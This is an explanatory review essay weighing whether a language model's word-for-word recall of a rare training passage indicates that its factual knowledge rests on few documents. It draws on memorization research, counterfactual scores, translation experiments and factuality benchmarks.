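# Verbatim recall as a sign that a language model's knowledge rests on few documents

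## Verbatim recall, factual knowledge and the proposed warning sign

A language model is a program that learns to predict how a text continues by training on a very large body of text, called its training corpus. Verbatim recall occurs when the model reproduces a passage word for word because the passage was in that corpus. Most research on verbatim recall concerns privacy and copyright, since a model that recites its training text can reveal a phone number or reproduce a chapter of a novel. Recall might also be a warning sign about the model's knowledge. If a model can recite a rare passage, what it says about the subject may come from very few documents, and answers based on so few documents may deserve less trust.

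### Reciting a passage and answering a question

A language model is trained to predict each token in a passage, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the token that comes next in the passage gets a slightly higher probability. This procedure does not train wording and content separately. The model can get better at predicting a sentence because its parameters fit that exact string of words, or because they hold the fact that the sentence reports.

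In an invented example, a village history society has one web page about the footbridge at Thornley Wick, which includes the sentence "In 1887 the clockmaker Edith Marrable paid for the footbridge at Thornley Wick, after the spring flood carried off the ferry." No other text mentions Marrable. A model needs only one string of words to predict that page. Tower Bridge in London, by contrast, opened in 1894, and newspapers, guidebooks and engineering histories give that year in hundreds of different sentences, many by writers who worked from separate records. One string isn't enough to predict all of these sentences, which have in common the link between the bridge and the year.

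The usual test for recitation comes from Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They call a string *s* extractable with *k* tokens of context if the corpus contains a *k*-token opening *p* directly followed by *s*, and the model, given *p*, produces exactly *s* by picking the most probable token at each step. They took passages from the corpus, gave the model everything except the last 50 tokens (about 25 words), and compared its continuation with the original. For the village page, a tester would paste in the text up to "In 1887" and see how the model continues. Longer openings make recitation more likely. In a sample weighted towards repeated passages, a model with 6 billion parameters completed 33% of them from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450, so a failure to recite does not show that the passage left no trace in the model.

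Researchers use both "extractable" and "discoverable" to describe the test that Carlini and colleagues ran. Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024) distinguish the two terms in their survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*. They call text "extractable" if an outsider can draw it out without having the corpus, and "discoverable" if prompting the model with the text's true opening brings it out.

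An exact match, meaning output identical to a passage in the corpus, counts as verbatim recall only if it comes from memory of that passage. Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on a different corpus, and it completed about 6% of the passages correctly, compared with 40% for a model of similar size trained on them. The passages GPT-2 got right were largely number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases.

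Factual memorization is the ability to state or use a fact from training in new wording. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) test for it in *FictionalQA* by asking a model about facts that appeared in its training only inside documents. They note that models very often learn facts without being able to recite any document that contains them. It is stranger for a model to recite a document without being able to use the facts in it.

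Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, produced it on purpose. They wrote six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people and trained small models (124 to 682 million parameters) on them from scratch, over hundreds of passes. The models learned to predict the first token of each fact in a biography with more than 99% accuracy. They then trained the models further on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the same kinds of questions about the other half. With one biography per person, average accuracy was 9.7%, and much of that came from birth dates, which always came right after the name. With five biographies per person, in different wording and sentence order, average accuracy was 96.6%.

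To find the reason, they used a simple classifier to read the model's internal state partway through a biography. It could hardly identify the person's employer until the last word before the employer's name. The model had linked the employer to the preceding text rather than to the person, and a question supplies only the person's name. When the model was trained on the five varied versions, the classifier could identify all six facts almost as soon as the name had appeared. A model trained without the varied versions might complete the sentence about Edith Marrable perfectly but be unable to answer a question about who paid for the bridge.

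Those models were tiny and their text was artificial, but much larger models show the same gap. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, giving them each article's text up to the point where the fact appears. It counted a fact as encoded if the model supplied the missing name or date in more than half of its gradable tries, either by completing the text or by answering a question placed after it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts. The paper also tested the models without the article text, where they had to pass four differently worded questions about a fact. Without intermediate reasoning, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed on 26–34% of the facts. Reasoning before answering reduced the failure rate to 11–12%. Supplying one missing name is easier than reciting 50 tokens, so these figures do not measure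 verbatim recall, but they show that a current model can complete a fact in its original context and miss it elsewhere.

### Documents, copies and sources

A duplicate is a further copy of a passage in the corpus, and a near-duplicate is a copy with small changes. The document count of a passage or fact is the number of training documents that contain it. Independent sources are documents that report a fact without copying it from one another. If 200 travel sites copy the Thornley Wick page, the document count rises from 1 to 201, but the number of independent sources stays at 1.

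A rare passage also need not contain a rare fact. A forgotten pamphlet may describe the opening of Tower Bridge in a sentence that occurs nowhere else. If a model recites that sentence, the passage has a document count of one, even though the fact has a document count in the hundreds. The proposed warning needs to detect thin grounding, where a model's knowledge of a fact depends on very few independent sources, and the rarity of a sentence is at best a clue to that.

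### The proposal and its two links

The proposed warning sign depends on two claims. The first is that verbatim recall of a rare passage shows that the model's knowledge of what the passage reports comes from few documents. The second is that knowledge from few documents is unreliable. Recitation can be used to flag doubtful answers only if both claims hold, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. For example, models might do badly on obscure local history while the passages they recite are mostly famous ones.

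The warning sign depends on the passage being rare, which recitation alone does not establish. A tester with access to the corpus can count the copies directly, so the recitation is useful only if it adds evidence that the model's answer depends on that passage. A tester without the corpus has to guess from the recitation whether the passage is rare.

"Unreliable" can mean that the source is false. The history society may have misread a ledger, and the correct year may be 1878. Satvaty and colleagues point out that inaccurate or outdated training text can resurface in a model's output, and a model that recites a text exactly will repeat its errors. If one guidebook makes a mistake about Tower Bridge, the model has also been trained on hundreds of other texts about the bridge.

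It can also mean that the source is right but the model garbles it, for instance by crediting the bridge to a better-known clockmaker. Recitation doesn't work well as a warning of this error, because a model that reproduces the sentence exactly has not garbled it, at least on that occasion.

The model may also answer one form of a question correctly and fail on another, depending on how the wording changes. Calderon and colleagues compared questions close to the source's wording with natural rephrasings in 104 statistical tests and found no significant effect. But GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when the question reversed it. The Thornley Wick page mentions Marrable before the bridge, so "Who paid for the footbridge?" is the reversed question, and it is the one most people would ask. *The Future of Facts* (2026) makes a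 related distinction between recalling a fact and recognizing it, two abilities that emerge at different points in training. The name in the question may matter too. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes having memorized a fact about a person or place from being able to retrieve it through a particular name.

Phrasing has a larger effect when the prompt contains a statement that contradicts what the model learned. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) reports experiments on 31 models in which phrasing alone could shift a model's reliance on memorized knowledge by up to 80 percentage points. That shift measures whether the model follows its memory or the prompt, so it is weak evidence about accuracy when the two don't conflict.

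A model can recite a text verbatim even when the text is false or when the model fails a reversed question, but recitation is some evidence against garbling. A test that groups all wrong answers together will obscure these differences.

### How factuality tests score an answer

Most tests of factual knowledge do lump them together. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimpleQA, a widely used test of 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. A second language model grades each reply against a reference answer. A reply is correct if it contains the reference answer and does not contradict it, incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge, and not attempted if it neither contains nor contradicts it.

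One human trainer wrote each question and its reference answer, with a supporting link, and another answered the question independently. Wei and colleagues kept the question only if the two answers agreed and the sources covered at least two web domains. They estimated from a third trainer's check of 1,000 questions that about 3% of the items were faulty, some because reputable sites disagree (two give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve). Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) later cut the set to 1,000 questions for *SimpleQA Verified*. They removed near-repeats, including most of the 119 questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities, and dropped or corrected items with conflicting sources.

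Anyone scoring a test has to decide how to count the questions a model declines to answer. Wei and colleagues combine the share of all questions answered correctly, *a*, with the share correct among those attempted, *b*, in the harmonic mean 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*). A model that answers every question and gets 30% right scores 30%. A model that gets 80% of its attempts right, but declines so many questions that it gets only 19% of the total right, scores about the same. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) drew the 6,000 questions in *AA-Omniscience* from academic and industry sources. Its publisher, Artificial Analysis, explains that the test's index rewards correct answers and penalizes wrong ones, but doesn't penalize declining. On Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, an independent scoreboard, every question has come with an instruction to guess since August 2026. Before that change, Claude Haiku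 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. A model that declines the question about Marrable may therefore avoid a penalty on one test and lose a point on another.

Scores have risen fast. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 54.5% on SimpleQA Verified for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported that Google's then-unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate of hallucination (fluent output that is false or unsupported) among models that answered at least 45% of questions correctly on the November 2026 version of AA-Omniscience.

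The tests' most serious omission, for the proposed warning, results from how their questions are chosen. SimpleQA's two-domain rule would have excluded the Thornley Wick fact, as would the closed-book part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which requires Wikipedia to support every answer. Haas and colleagues also dropped 809 questions whose reference pages belonged to publishers that restrict AI companies' use of their sites, because the answers to niche questions might be on very few websites. The tests therefore include fewer of the facts found in few documents, which are the ones the proposal concerns. Two domains may also not be independent sources, and if both copy the same error, a model that repeats it is scored as correct.

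Grading a single reply also hides how much a model's answers vary when a question is repeated. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind exam that measures how often models get easy questions right every time. The top model scored 92.4%. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored their accuracy, source attribution and consistency. Wei and colleagues leave open whether skill at short answers carries over to long ones.

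### Three views of what recall indicates

Verbatim recall can be read as a warning sign, because a model that recites a passage found once in its corpus has drawn on that one document, and what it can tell about the subject may depend on it. This idea can be measured by counterfactual memorization, which is how much better models predict a document when it was in their training data than when it was left out. Recall can also be read as a sign of abundant evidence, because repetition in the corpus makes a passage more extractable, so a recited passage is likely to be a common one. A third view is that recall is uninformative by itself. An exact match may come from rote memory or from a model's general grasp of language, which can produce what Potts (2026), in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, calls "memorization illusions", so the number of sources can't be inferred from the match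 alone.

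## The case for the warning: rare passages that depend on one document

When a model's knowledge of a subject comes from one document, nothing else in the corpus can correct that document's mistakes, and a small change in the prompt might make the model fail. This is the best argument for treating recall of a rare passage as a warning. Researchers have found evidence for its steps in language models, image classifiers and translation systems, but none has made the whole argument.

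### Models with and without the document

A recited passage may be one that the model met thousands of times in training. To pick out memorized text that is rare, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, compared models that had a document in their training data with models that did not. For a document *x*, the counterfactual memorization score is

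mem(*x*) = (average accuracy on *x* of models trained with *x*) − (average accuracy on *x* of models trained without *x*).

Accuracy is the share of the document's tokens that a model predicts correctly, given the true text up to each one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that models trained on the Thornley Wick page predict 0.90 of its tokens correctly and models trained without it predict 0.35. The difference, 0.55, is the page's score. Suppose also that a weather site generates a page from a template, changing little except the name of the town. Models trained with that page predict 0.95 of its tokens correctly, but models trained without it still predict 0.92 because they were trained on hundreds of similar pages. The weather page therefore scores only 0.03, even though it is easier to predict than the Thornley Wick page.

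Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Any given document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300, so the same 400 models yielded a score for every document. Comparing just two models that differ by one document would not give a usable score, because chance differences between training runs would obscure the document's effect. The researchers ran the experiment separately for news articles, web pages and Wikipedia articles. Each model had about 112 million parameters and was trained for 60 passes over its documents.

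Among the news articles, an announcement in capital letters scored 0.65 and a report about a Texas student's suspension scored 0.28. Notices about stock options, which a website had generated from a template, scored about 0.04. Zhang and colleagues also searched the news collection for near-duplicates and found at least one for about 38,000 of the 2.01 million articles. Among those 38,000, articles with more near-duplicates tended to have lower scores (correlation −0.39).

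Near-copies lower a document's score because a model that lacks the document may still have trained on a near-copy. Each model trains on a quarter of the corpus, so any one near-copy is absent from three-quarters of the models. Suppose a single copy is enough to raise accuracy on the Thornley Wick page from 0.35 to 0.90, and the corpus holds *k* near-copies besides the page itself. The page's score is then 0.55 × 0.75ᵏ, which is 0.41 with one near-copy, 0.17 with four and 0.03 with ten.

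A high score therefore makes it unlikely that the corpus holds many near-copies, and the warning depends on that. But the score applies to a text, not to the facts in it, so the forgotten pamphlet about Tower Bridge could score high because of its odd phrasing. Many of the highest-scoring documents in the experiment had an unusual form, with capitals, tables or a mixture of languages. A low score can also mislead, since 200 copies of the Thornley Wick page would bring its score almost to zero without adding an independent source.

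Rarity doesn't guarantee a high score either. About 98% of the news articles had no near-duplicate, yet 85% of all the articles never scored above 0.2 during training. Text can score low because it is easy to predict without having seen it, or because it is so irregular that even the models trained on it did not learn it.

### What one document changes elsewhere

The warning is about answers, so it matters whether a document affects anything besides the model's predictions of its own text. Zhang and colleagues measured this with counterfactual influence, which uses the same subtraction but checks accuracy on a different text, *x′*:

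infl(*x* ⇒ *x′*) = (average accuracy on *x′* of models trained with *x*) − (average accuracy on *x′* of models trained without *x*).

They calculated how much each training document influenced texts that they had kept out of training. For most of these held-out texts, no single training document mattered, but a few depended noticeably on one document or a handful. One held-out news report, about a book of conversations with the former pope Benedict XVI, was almost identical to a training document, which had an influence of 0.12 on it. A held-out report of a turkey recall differed in more details from a training document about the same recall, and the influence was 0.04.

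Documents with low memorization scores had little influence on any held-out text. Influence tended to rise with the score but dropped sharply above 0.4. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many of the documents above 0.4 are poor text, which a model can learn only by rote and which doesn't help it predict other text. Others may contain rare and useful information, but the held-out set was much smaller than the training set and may have had nothing on the same subject. The documents with the highest scores are therefore not necessarily the best place to look for facts that rest on one document.

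Strong influence in this experiment usually came with long stretches of shared wording. Zhang and colleagues suspected that more capable models would also show influence between texts that say the same thing in different words, but did not test this. Their results show that one news report can help a model predict a near-copy, but not whether removing the Thornley Wick page would change a model's answer to "Who paid for the footbridge?"

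Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, came closer to that case by using questions and answers. They further trained 1,000 copies of a model with 1.3 billion parameters on random halves of a set of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Of the records, 1,000 were unique. The other 500 consisted of 100 questions, each paired with its true answer and with four versions of that answer in which one token had been replaced. For each prediction, the researchers divided the influence of the most influential record by that of the second most influential. The ratio averaged 9.1 for unique records, a very direct sign that those predictions depended on one source, and 1.3 for records with near-duplicates.

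Yet the models were bad at reproducing the unique answers. When Meeus and colleagues gave them the questions, the average BLEU score, which measures overlap with the training answer from 0 to 1, was 0.07 for unique records and 0.36 for records with near-duplicates. Text with more duplicates is easier to extract, so a recitation test will tend to miss records that depend on one source. But Zhang and colleagues point out that a rare document can have a high memorization score and also be reproduced verbatim under the right prompt. The warning applies to such passages, and its usefulness depends on how common they are.

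### Learning from a single example

A theory that predates the work on language models partly explains why a model that depends on one document might be less reliable. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, considered programs that learn to label examples, such as photographs of birds. The photographs fall into many small groups, such as those showing a certain species from a certain angle or half hidden by leaves. A few groups are common and many are rare, which gives the data a long tail. In any training set, some groups will have exactly one example.

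A learner can memorize the label of such an example, or ignore it and predict from the other groups. Memorizing helps if the group makes up about one in *n* of all cases, where *n* is the size of the training set, because the learner will probably meet the group again. It doesn't help if the group is so rare that the learner never will. The learner cannot tell from one example which of these is true. Feldman proved that a learner has to memorize the single examples, including the useless ones, to get close to the best possible accuracy. In one of his calculations there are 50,000 groups, the *i*-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*, and the learner sees 50,000 examples. About 17% of those examples are the only ones from their group. A learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate, which is about 15% when there are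 ten equally common labels.

The theory's treatment of wrong labels gives the warning some support. When a mislabeled example belongs to a group with many others, the learner can infer the correct label from the rest. When the example is alone, the learner's best policy is usually to accept its label. Feldman's theorem is about labels, but the same reasoning extends naturally to facts. The model can use other documents to correct one guidebook's mistake about Tower Bridge, but it has no other source for the year on the history society's page, so that year remains its best guess even if it is wrong.

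The theory is also an objection to the warning, because it implies that memorizing rare cases makes a learner more accurate overall. Feldman and Zhang (2020) found experimental support for this in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They estimated memorization scores for ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and about 32% of the training images scored 0.3 or more. Removing these images lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing an equally large random set lowered it by about 2.6. They also found 1,462 test images whose correct labeling depended strongly on at least one memorized training image. For 1,298 of these, it depended strongly on exactly one.

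Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, found the same pattern in three language tasks. The most memorized training examples tended to be atypical, such as negative film reviews full of praise, and removing them lowered accuracy more than removing random examples. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the idea to new combinations of rare features.

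Memorizing is even more clearly useful for facts, since no general rule would lead a model to the name Edith Marrable. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) separates atomic-fact memory, which holds the facts that rules don't supply, from excess memorization, a record of which examples happened to be in the training data. According to its analysis, a model with too little memory for facts gives true and false statements similar scores, and no confidence threshold can fix that afterwards. A model that has memorized the Thornley Wick page is more likely to be right about the bridge than one that hasn't. The warning therefore makes sense only as a comparison with facts that have many independent sources.

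### Adding one word to a memorized sentence

The closest thing to a direct test of whether memorized material is brittle comes from machine translation. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) started from Feldman's theory and proposed, in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, that slight changes to a sentence are most likely to cause hallucinations when the translation model has memorized that sentence.

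They trained ten German-to-English models with 42 million parameters each, every one on a random selection of about 101,000 sentence pairs from a set of 160,000. As Zhang and colleagues did with documents, they scored each pair by how much better the models translated it when they had trained on it. They took the 100 pairs with the highest scores and 100 random pairs from the rest, and added a common word to the start of each German sentence, trying 30 words in turn. They counted a hallucination when a model translated the original sentence at least passably but its translation of the sentence with the added word had almost nothing in common with the first.

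At least one of the added words made the models hallucinate on 51 of the 100 most memorized sentences, for a total of 431 hallucinations. The 100 random sentences produced only one hallucination. The models' attention, a measure of which input words they draw on as they translate, was also more concentrated for the memorized sentences. This fits the idea that the models had tied each memorized translation to a few cues in the input, which an extra word could disturb.

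The size of the gap depends on the measure of translation quality used to calculate the memorization score. The figures of 51 and 1 come from a measure of overlapping character sequences. With BLEU, which compares sequences of words, the figures were 42 and 2. When Raunak and colleagues counted only translations that matched the reference exactly, the figures were 8 and 4, a difference that chance could easily produce. They attribute the smaller gap to the coarseness of the measure, which is plausible because few translations match a reference exactly. Still, the exact-match score is the closest of the three to verbatim recall, and it gives the weakest result.

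Dankers, Titov and Hupkes (2023) returned to the question with more data in *Memorisation Cartography*. They trained 40 models for each of five language pairs, with a million sentence pairs in each, and scored the sentence pairs in much the same way. They then removed different groups of sentence pairs and trained new models. Removing the highly memorized pairs generally harmed translation quality the most, and it also made the new models hallucinate more often. But when they looked at which sentences triggered hallucinations, they found that models were more likely to hallucinate on highly memorized sentences only if they had trained on them. If these sentences were simply difficult, they would trip up any model, so the results suggest that the hallucinations are related to training on them.

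A sentence can improve the model's translations in general even if the model's own translation of that sentence is easy to disrupt. If factual knowledge works the same way, a model might answer the question about the footbridge correctly in one form and fail when the user adds an irrelevant word. But neither team asked its models factual questions. A hallucination in these tests is a drastic change in the output, whether or not the output is true. The experiments measure stability, so a model that consistently repeated a false date would not count as hallucinating.

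### Small models, many passes and high costs

Most of this evidence comes from models that are tiny by current standards and were trained in ways that encourage memorization. Zhang and colleagues' models began to overfit after about five of their 60 passes through the training data, meaning their accuracy on new text started to fall. More passes produced more memorization. A large language model may be trained on most of its corpus only once or a few times, so one document may have a much weaker effect on it.

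*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) came closer to ordinary training, with models of 1 billion or 8 billion parameters trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. The researchers inserted passages, biographies and test questions into this text, choosing at random which ones would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a question and its answer raised accuracy on three of the test sets, including PopQA, a set of short factual questions. So one document can affect a model's answers without 60 passes. However, the models saw the questions in the same form in training and testing, so this is evidence more about remembering an item than about using what it says.

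With the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens generally memorized less than models trained on 100 billion. When the researchers inserted texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished models had forgotten them. Commercial corpora are far larger (Llama 3, released in 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens), so a typical page that appears once should be memorized less. Larger models partly offset this because they memorize from fewer copies.

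A different objection is that the counterfactual score does not reliably indicate how rare a string is. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, tested 18 models with 0.5 billion to 13 billion parameters, mainly on artificial languages whose grammar they controlled. They confirmed that counterfactual scores do not rise with frequency as recitation does, but the inverse relationship that Zhang and colleagues found did not always hold. Rarer strings scored higher in some comparisons, while in others frequent and infrequent strings scored about the same. A string with no copies can also score low, because the model can predict it from grammatical patterns the string shares with others.

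Ghosh and colleagues also argue that the score exaggerates memorization. It compares models trained with and without a string at the same point in training, when the model without the string may still be improving. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the prediction error on a string is 0.5 for a model trained with it and 0.8 for a model trained without it. The gap, as a share of the larger error, is 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38. If the model without the string later reaches an error of 0.6 by learning from other strings, only the remaining 0.1 is a sign of memory for that string, and the share falls to 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. Ghosh and colleagues call this stricter measure contextual memorization. Even by this measure, some memorization was unavoidable when the models had learned a language as well as they could, which extends Feldman's conclusion from labeling to generating text.

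The practical objection is that this method requires training many models. Zhang and colleagues found that using 192 models gave almost exactly the same ranking of documents as using 400, but nobody is going to train 192 versions of a leading commercial model to check where an answer came from. Zheng and Jiang avoided repeated training by estimating mathematically how a trained model would change if one example counted for slightly less. That calculation took so much computation that they cut some of their training sets to 10,000 examples.

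### A score without retraining

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, proposed a cheaper test that needs only the finished model and a sample of its training text. It takes an opening *p* and the continuation *s* that follows it in the corpus. The sequence counts as memorized if it meets two conditions:

P(*s* | *p*) > *m* and P(*s* | *p*) / P(*s*) > *n*.

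P(*s* | *p*) is the probability that the model gives the continuation after its true opening, and P(*s*) is the average probability that it gives the same continuation after openings drawn at random from the corpus. The first condition selects text that the model is reasonably likely to reproduce, and the second excludes continuations that the model would readily produce in many settings.

Suppose a model gives the words "the clockmaker Edith Marrable" a probability of 0.4 after the opening of the village page and 0.0001 on average after random openings. The ratio is 4,000. A stock phrase with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 has a ratio of 4. Tiwari and colleagues set the threshold *n* at the average ratio for sentences such as "I look forward to hearing from you soon". They estimated P(*s*) from 5,000 random openings.

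To see whether the ratio could replace retraining, the researchers picked 50 passages from a Wikipedia-based corpus, each ending in a name. They trained a model with 124 million parameters on the full corpus, then one more model for each passage, with that passage left out. The correlation between their ratio and counterfactual memorization, both on a logarithmic scale, was 0.71. That is enough for a rough ranking, the use they recommend, but it leaves about half of the variation unexplained, and 50 passages is a small sample.

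They then applied the test to OPT and Llama, two families of openly available models, in sizes up to 13 billion parameters. In the largest models, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that met the first condition failed the second. The share was highest for short continuations that were names, many of them names of well-known politicians, celebrities and countries. Tiwari and colleagues also tested 1,000 sequences that each occur exactly once in a corpus called the Pile. About 40% of those that met the first condition still counted as common. So even when a passage occurs in only one document, a model may be able to produce it from general patterns without depending on that document.

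Among the names, the sequences with high ratios look more like the passages the warning describes. When Tiwari and colleagues searched the web for them, they found very few results, and for the highest-scoring one, only the page that was in the corpus. But longer boilerplate that many sites repeat word for word, such as companies' terms and conditions, also had high ratios. The ratio measures how closely a continuation is tied to its opening, not how many documents contain both. A model should give "1894" a much higher probability after a sentence about the opening of Tower Bridge than after a random one, so a fact with hundreds of sources can also have a high ratio.

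Tiwari and colleagues designed the test for questions of privacy and copyright, and they did not check whether high-scoring passages are associated with wrong answers. They also limited their large-scale tests to base models, which have learned only to continue text. Chatbots are trained further, which changes what they are likely to write, so random openings from the original corpus may give a biased estimate of P(*s*). The test would need adapting before anyone could use it on chatbots, the systems most people ask for facts.

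## The case against: exact recall usually marks text seen many times

Models are most likely to reproduce text word for word when it occurs many times in their corpus, as software licenses, Bible verses and website boilerplate do, though they can also recite some passages that occur only once. Kirchenbauer and colleagues call this link between repetition and extractable text the "most widely corroborated result" in research on memorization. Someone who sees a model recite a passage, and knows nothing else about it, therefore has reason to think that the passage is common. This counts against treating verbatim recall as a sign that the model's knowledge rests on few documents.

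### Recall and the number of copies

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues measured how repetition affects verbatim recall in GPT-Neo, a family of openly available models with up to 6 billion parameters, trained on the Pile. Because a random sample would have contained too few repeated passages to show a trend, they sorted passages into narrow groups by number of copies, from 2 to about 900, and drew 1,000 passages of each length from each group. The extractable share rose with the logarithm of the count, so going from 10 copies to 20 added about as many percentage points as going from 100 to 200. Given 150 tokens of context, the model with 2.7 billion parameters recited 53.6% of the passages that had 100 copies. The models rarely recited passages with only a few copies, and those the largest model did recite tended to be easy to complete.

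The relationship between copies and recall varies too much between models to infer a copy count from verbatim recall. OPT models, which were trained on a deduplicated corpus that overlaps with the Pile, showed similar trends but memorized far less. The OPT model with 66 billion parameters memorized a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which has 125 million. T5 models, which learn by filling gaps in a text, recalled passages with 138 to 158 copies more easily than passages with 159 to 196. Carlini and colleagues found that many passages in the first group were mostly blank space.

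Removing duplicates from the training data reduces recall, as we would expect if repetition causes recall. Of the passages repeated fewer than 35 times, a model trained on the original corpus recited 3.6%, and a model trained after exact repeats were removed recited 1.2%. Removal did not reduce recall of passages repeated more than about 100 times. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the procedure missed some copies, since there are several reasonable definitions of a duplicate.

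Repeated text may also be simpler than other text, and so easier to recite regardless of the number of copies. To control for this, Wei and colleagues chose at random how many copies of each passage to insert in the *Hubble* experiments. With four copies of a Wikipedia passage, the model with 8 billion parameters gave the passage a measurably higher probability, but its rate of exact recall had not clearly risen. Exact recall began to show at 16 copies. A model can therefore learn something from a passage well before it can recite it, so recitation suggests more exposure than the model needed to start learning the passage. When the researchers inserted the texts only in the last quarter of training, the model could reproduce more of them than when the same copies were spread over the whole run, so a rare page has a better chance of being recited if it appears late in training.

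The same pattern appears in models from the past year or so. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested three models whose entire training corpora could be searched. Comma, with 7 billion parameters, was trained on openly licensed English text. DFM Decoder is Comma trained further, mostly on Danish. OLMo 3, with 32 billion parameters, was trained on about 6 trillion tokens, mostly from the web. For each corpus, the researchers took 1,000 documents, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and sampled ten continuations. The table shows how often the next 50 tokens were exactly right, grouped by how many times the 100-token passage occurs in the corpus, with the number of prompts in parentheses.

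| Model and corpus | 1 copy | 2–9 copies | 10 or more copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, English | 0.9% (938) | 1.1% (36) | 48.5% (26) |
| DFM Decoder, Danish | 0.6% (941) | 4.4% (57) | 100% (2) |
| OLMo 3, English | 0.2% (86) | 0.9% (703) | 2.8% (211) |

Recall is highest in the last column for every model, although some of the groups are tiny. Comma was trained for 2 trillion tokens on a corpus of about 464 billion, so it went through each document about four times on average. Even a passage with only one copy in the corpus therefore gave the model several exposures, which weakens the inference from "seen many times" to "found in many documents".

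Repetition also matters in several newer experiments. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) lists it among the strongest influences on memorization. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) compares two 3-billion-parameter models, one trained left to right as usual and one trained to fill gaps in the middle of a text. Extraction from the second model stays low when a text is repeated only a few times, then rises steadily with more repetitions.

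Some models are an exception because they were trained to avoid recitation, so their failure to recite a passage is no evidence that it was rare. *Apertus* (2025) describes models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters whose training skipped selected tokens, so that they were never trained to predict long unbroken strings. The overlap between their output and book passages inserted into the training data stayed at the baseline however often those passages appeared.

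### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

A count of exact matches includes text that appeared many times in training, text the model could have inferred, and text it learned from a few exposures. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) separates these cases using Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile. A passage counts as memorized if the model, given 32 tokens, produces the next 32 exactly.

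They sorted the memorized passages by simple rules:

- Recitation covers passages with at least six duplicates in the corpus.
- Reconstruction covers passages that follow a repeating pattern, such as one word over and over, or an incrementing one, such as a numbered list. A model can complete these without having seen them.
- Recollection covers whatever is left.

The cutoff of six duplicates has an empirical basis. When passages had few duplicates, the researchers could tell memorized ones from unmemorized ones by how predictable the model found the text. The difference in predictability was largest at six duplicates and nearly vanished for heavily repeated passages.

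Recitation made up most of the memorized text at every model size and training stage studied. Much of the recited prose was website boilerplate, religious text and legal language. The recollected share grew fastest with model size, from 4.49% of memorized passages in the smallest model to 11.34% in the largest. It also grew during training, faster than repeated exposure alone would explain.

This growth makes the warning slightly more useful, because a recitation from a larger model is more likely to involve a passage with few copies. Even in the largest Pythia model, though, the chance was only about one in nine. The chance rose by roughly three percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, and at that pace it would reach about 17% in a model with a trillion parameters. That figure is unreliable, since later models differ from Pythia in their training data as well as their size.

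Recollection also includes cases where the warning doesn't apply. It covers passages with up to five duplicates, and the rules for reconstruction catch only the simplest patterns, so the weather site's template page would count as recollection if its exact wording were rare. Prashanth and colleagues found that recollected code consists largely of templates that their rules missed, and that recollected prose is often legal or liturgical. They suggest that the models memorize slight differences between versions of such texts, such as translations of scripture. A model that recites an unusual translation of a psalm still knows about the psalm from many documents.

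They also trained a simple statistical model to predict which passages Pythia would memorize. Among rare passages, those without rare tokens were more likely to be memorized, which suggests that a sentence containing an unusual name such as Marrable is less likely to be. An unpredictable opening made memorization more likely, probably because such an opening has only one continuation and so identifies the passage. The sentence about the footbridge has both rare tokens and an unpredictable opening to some degree.

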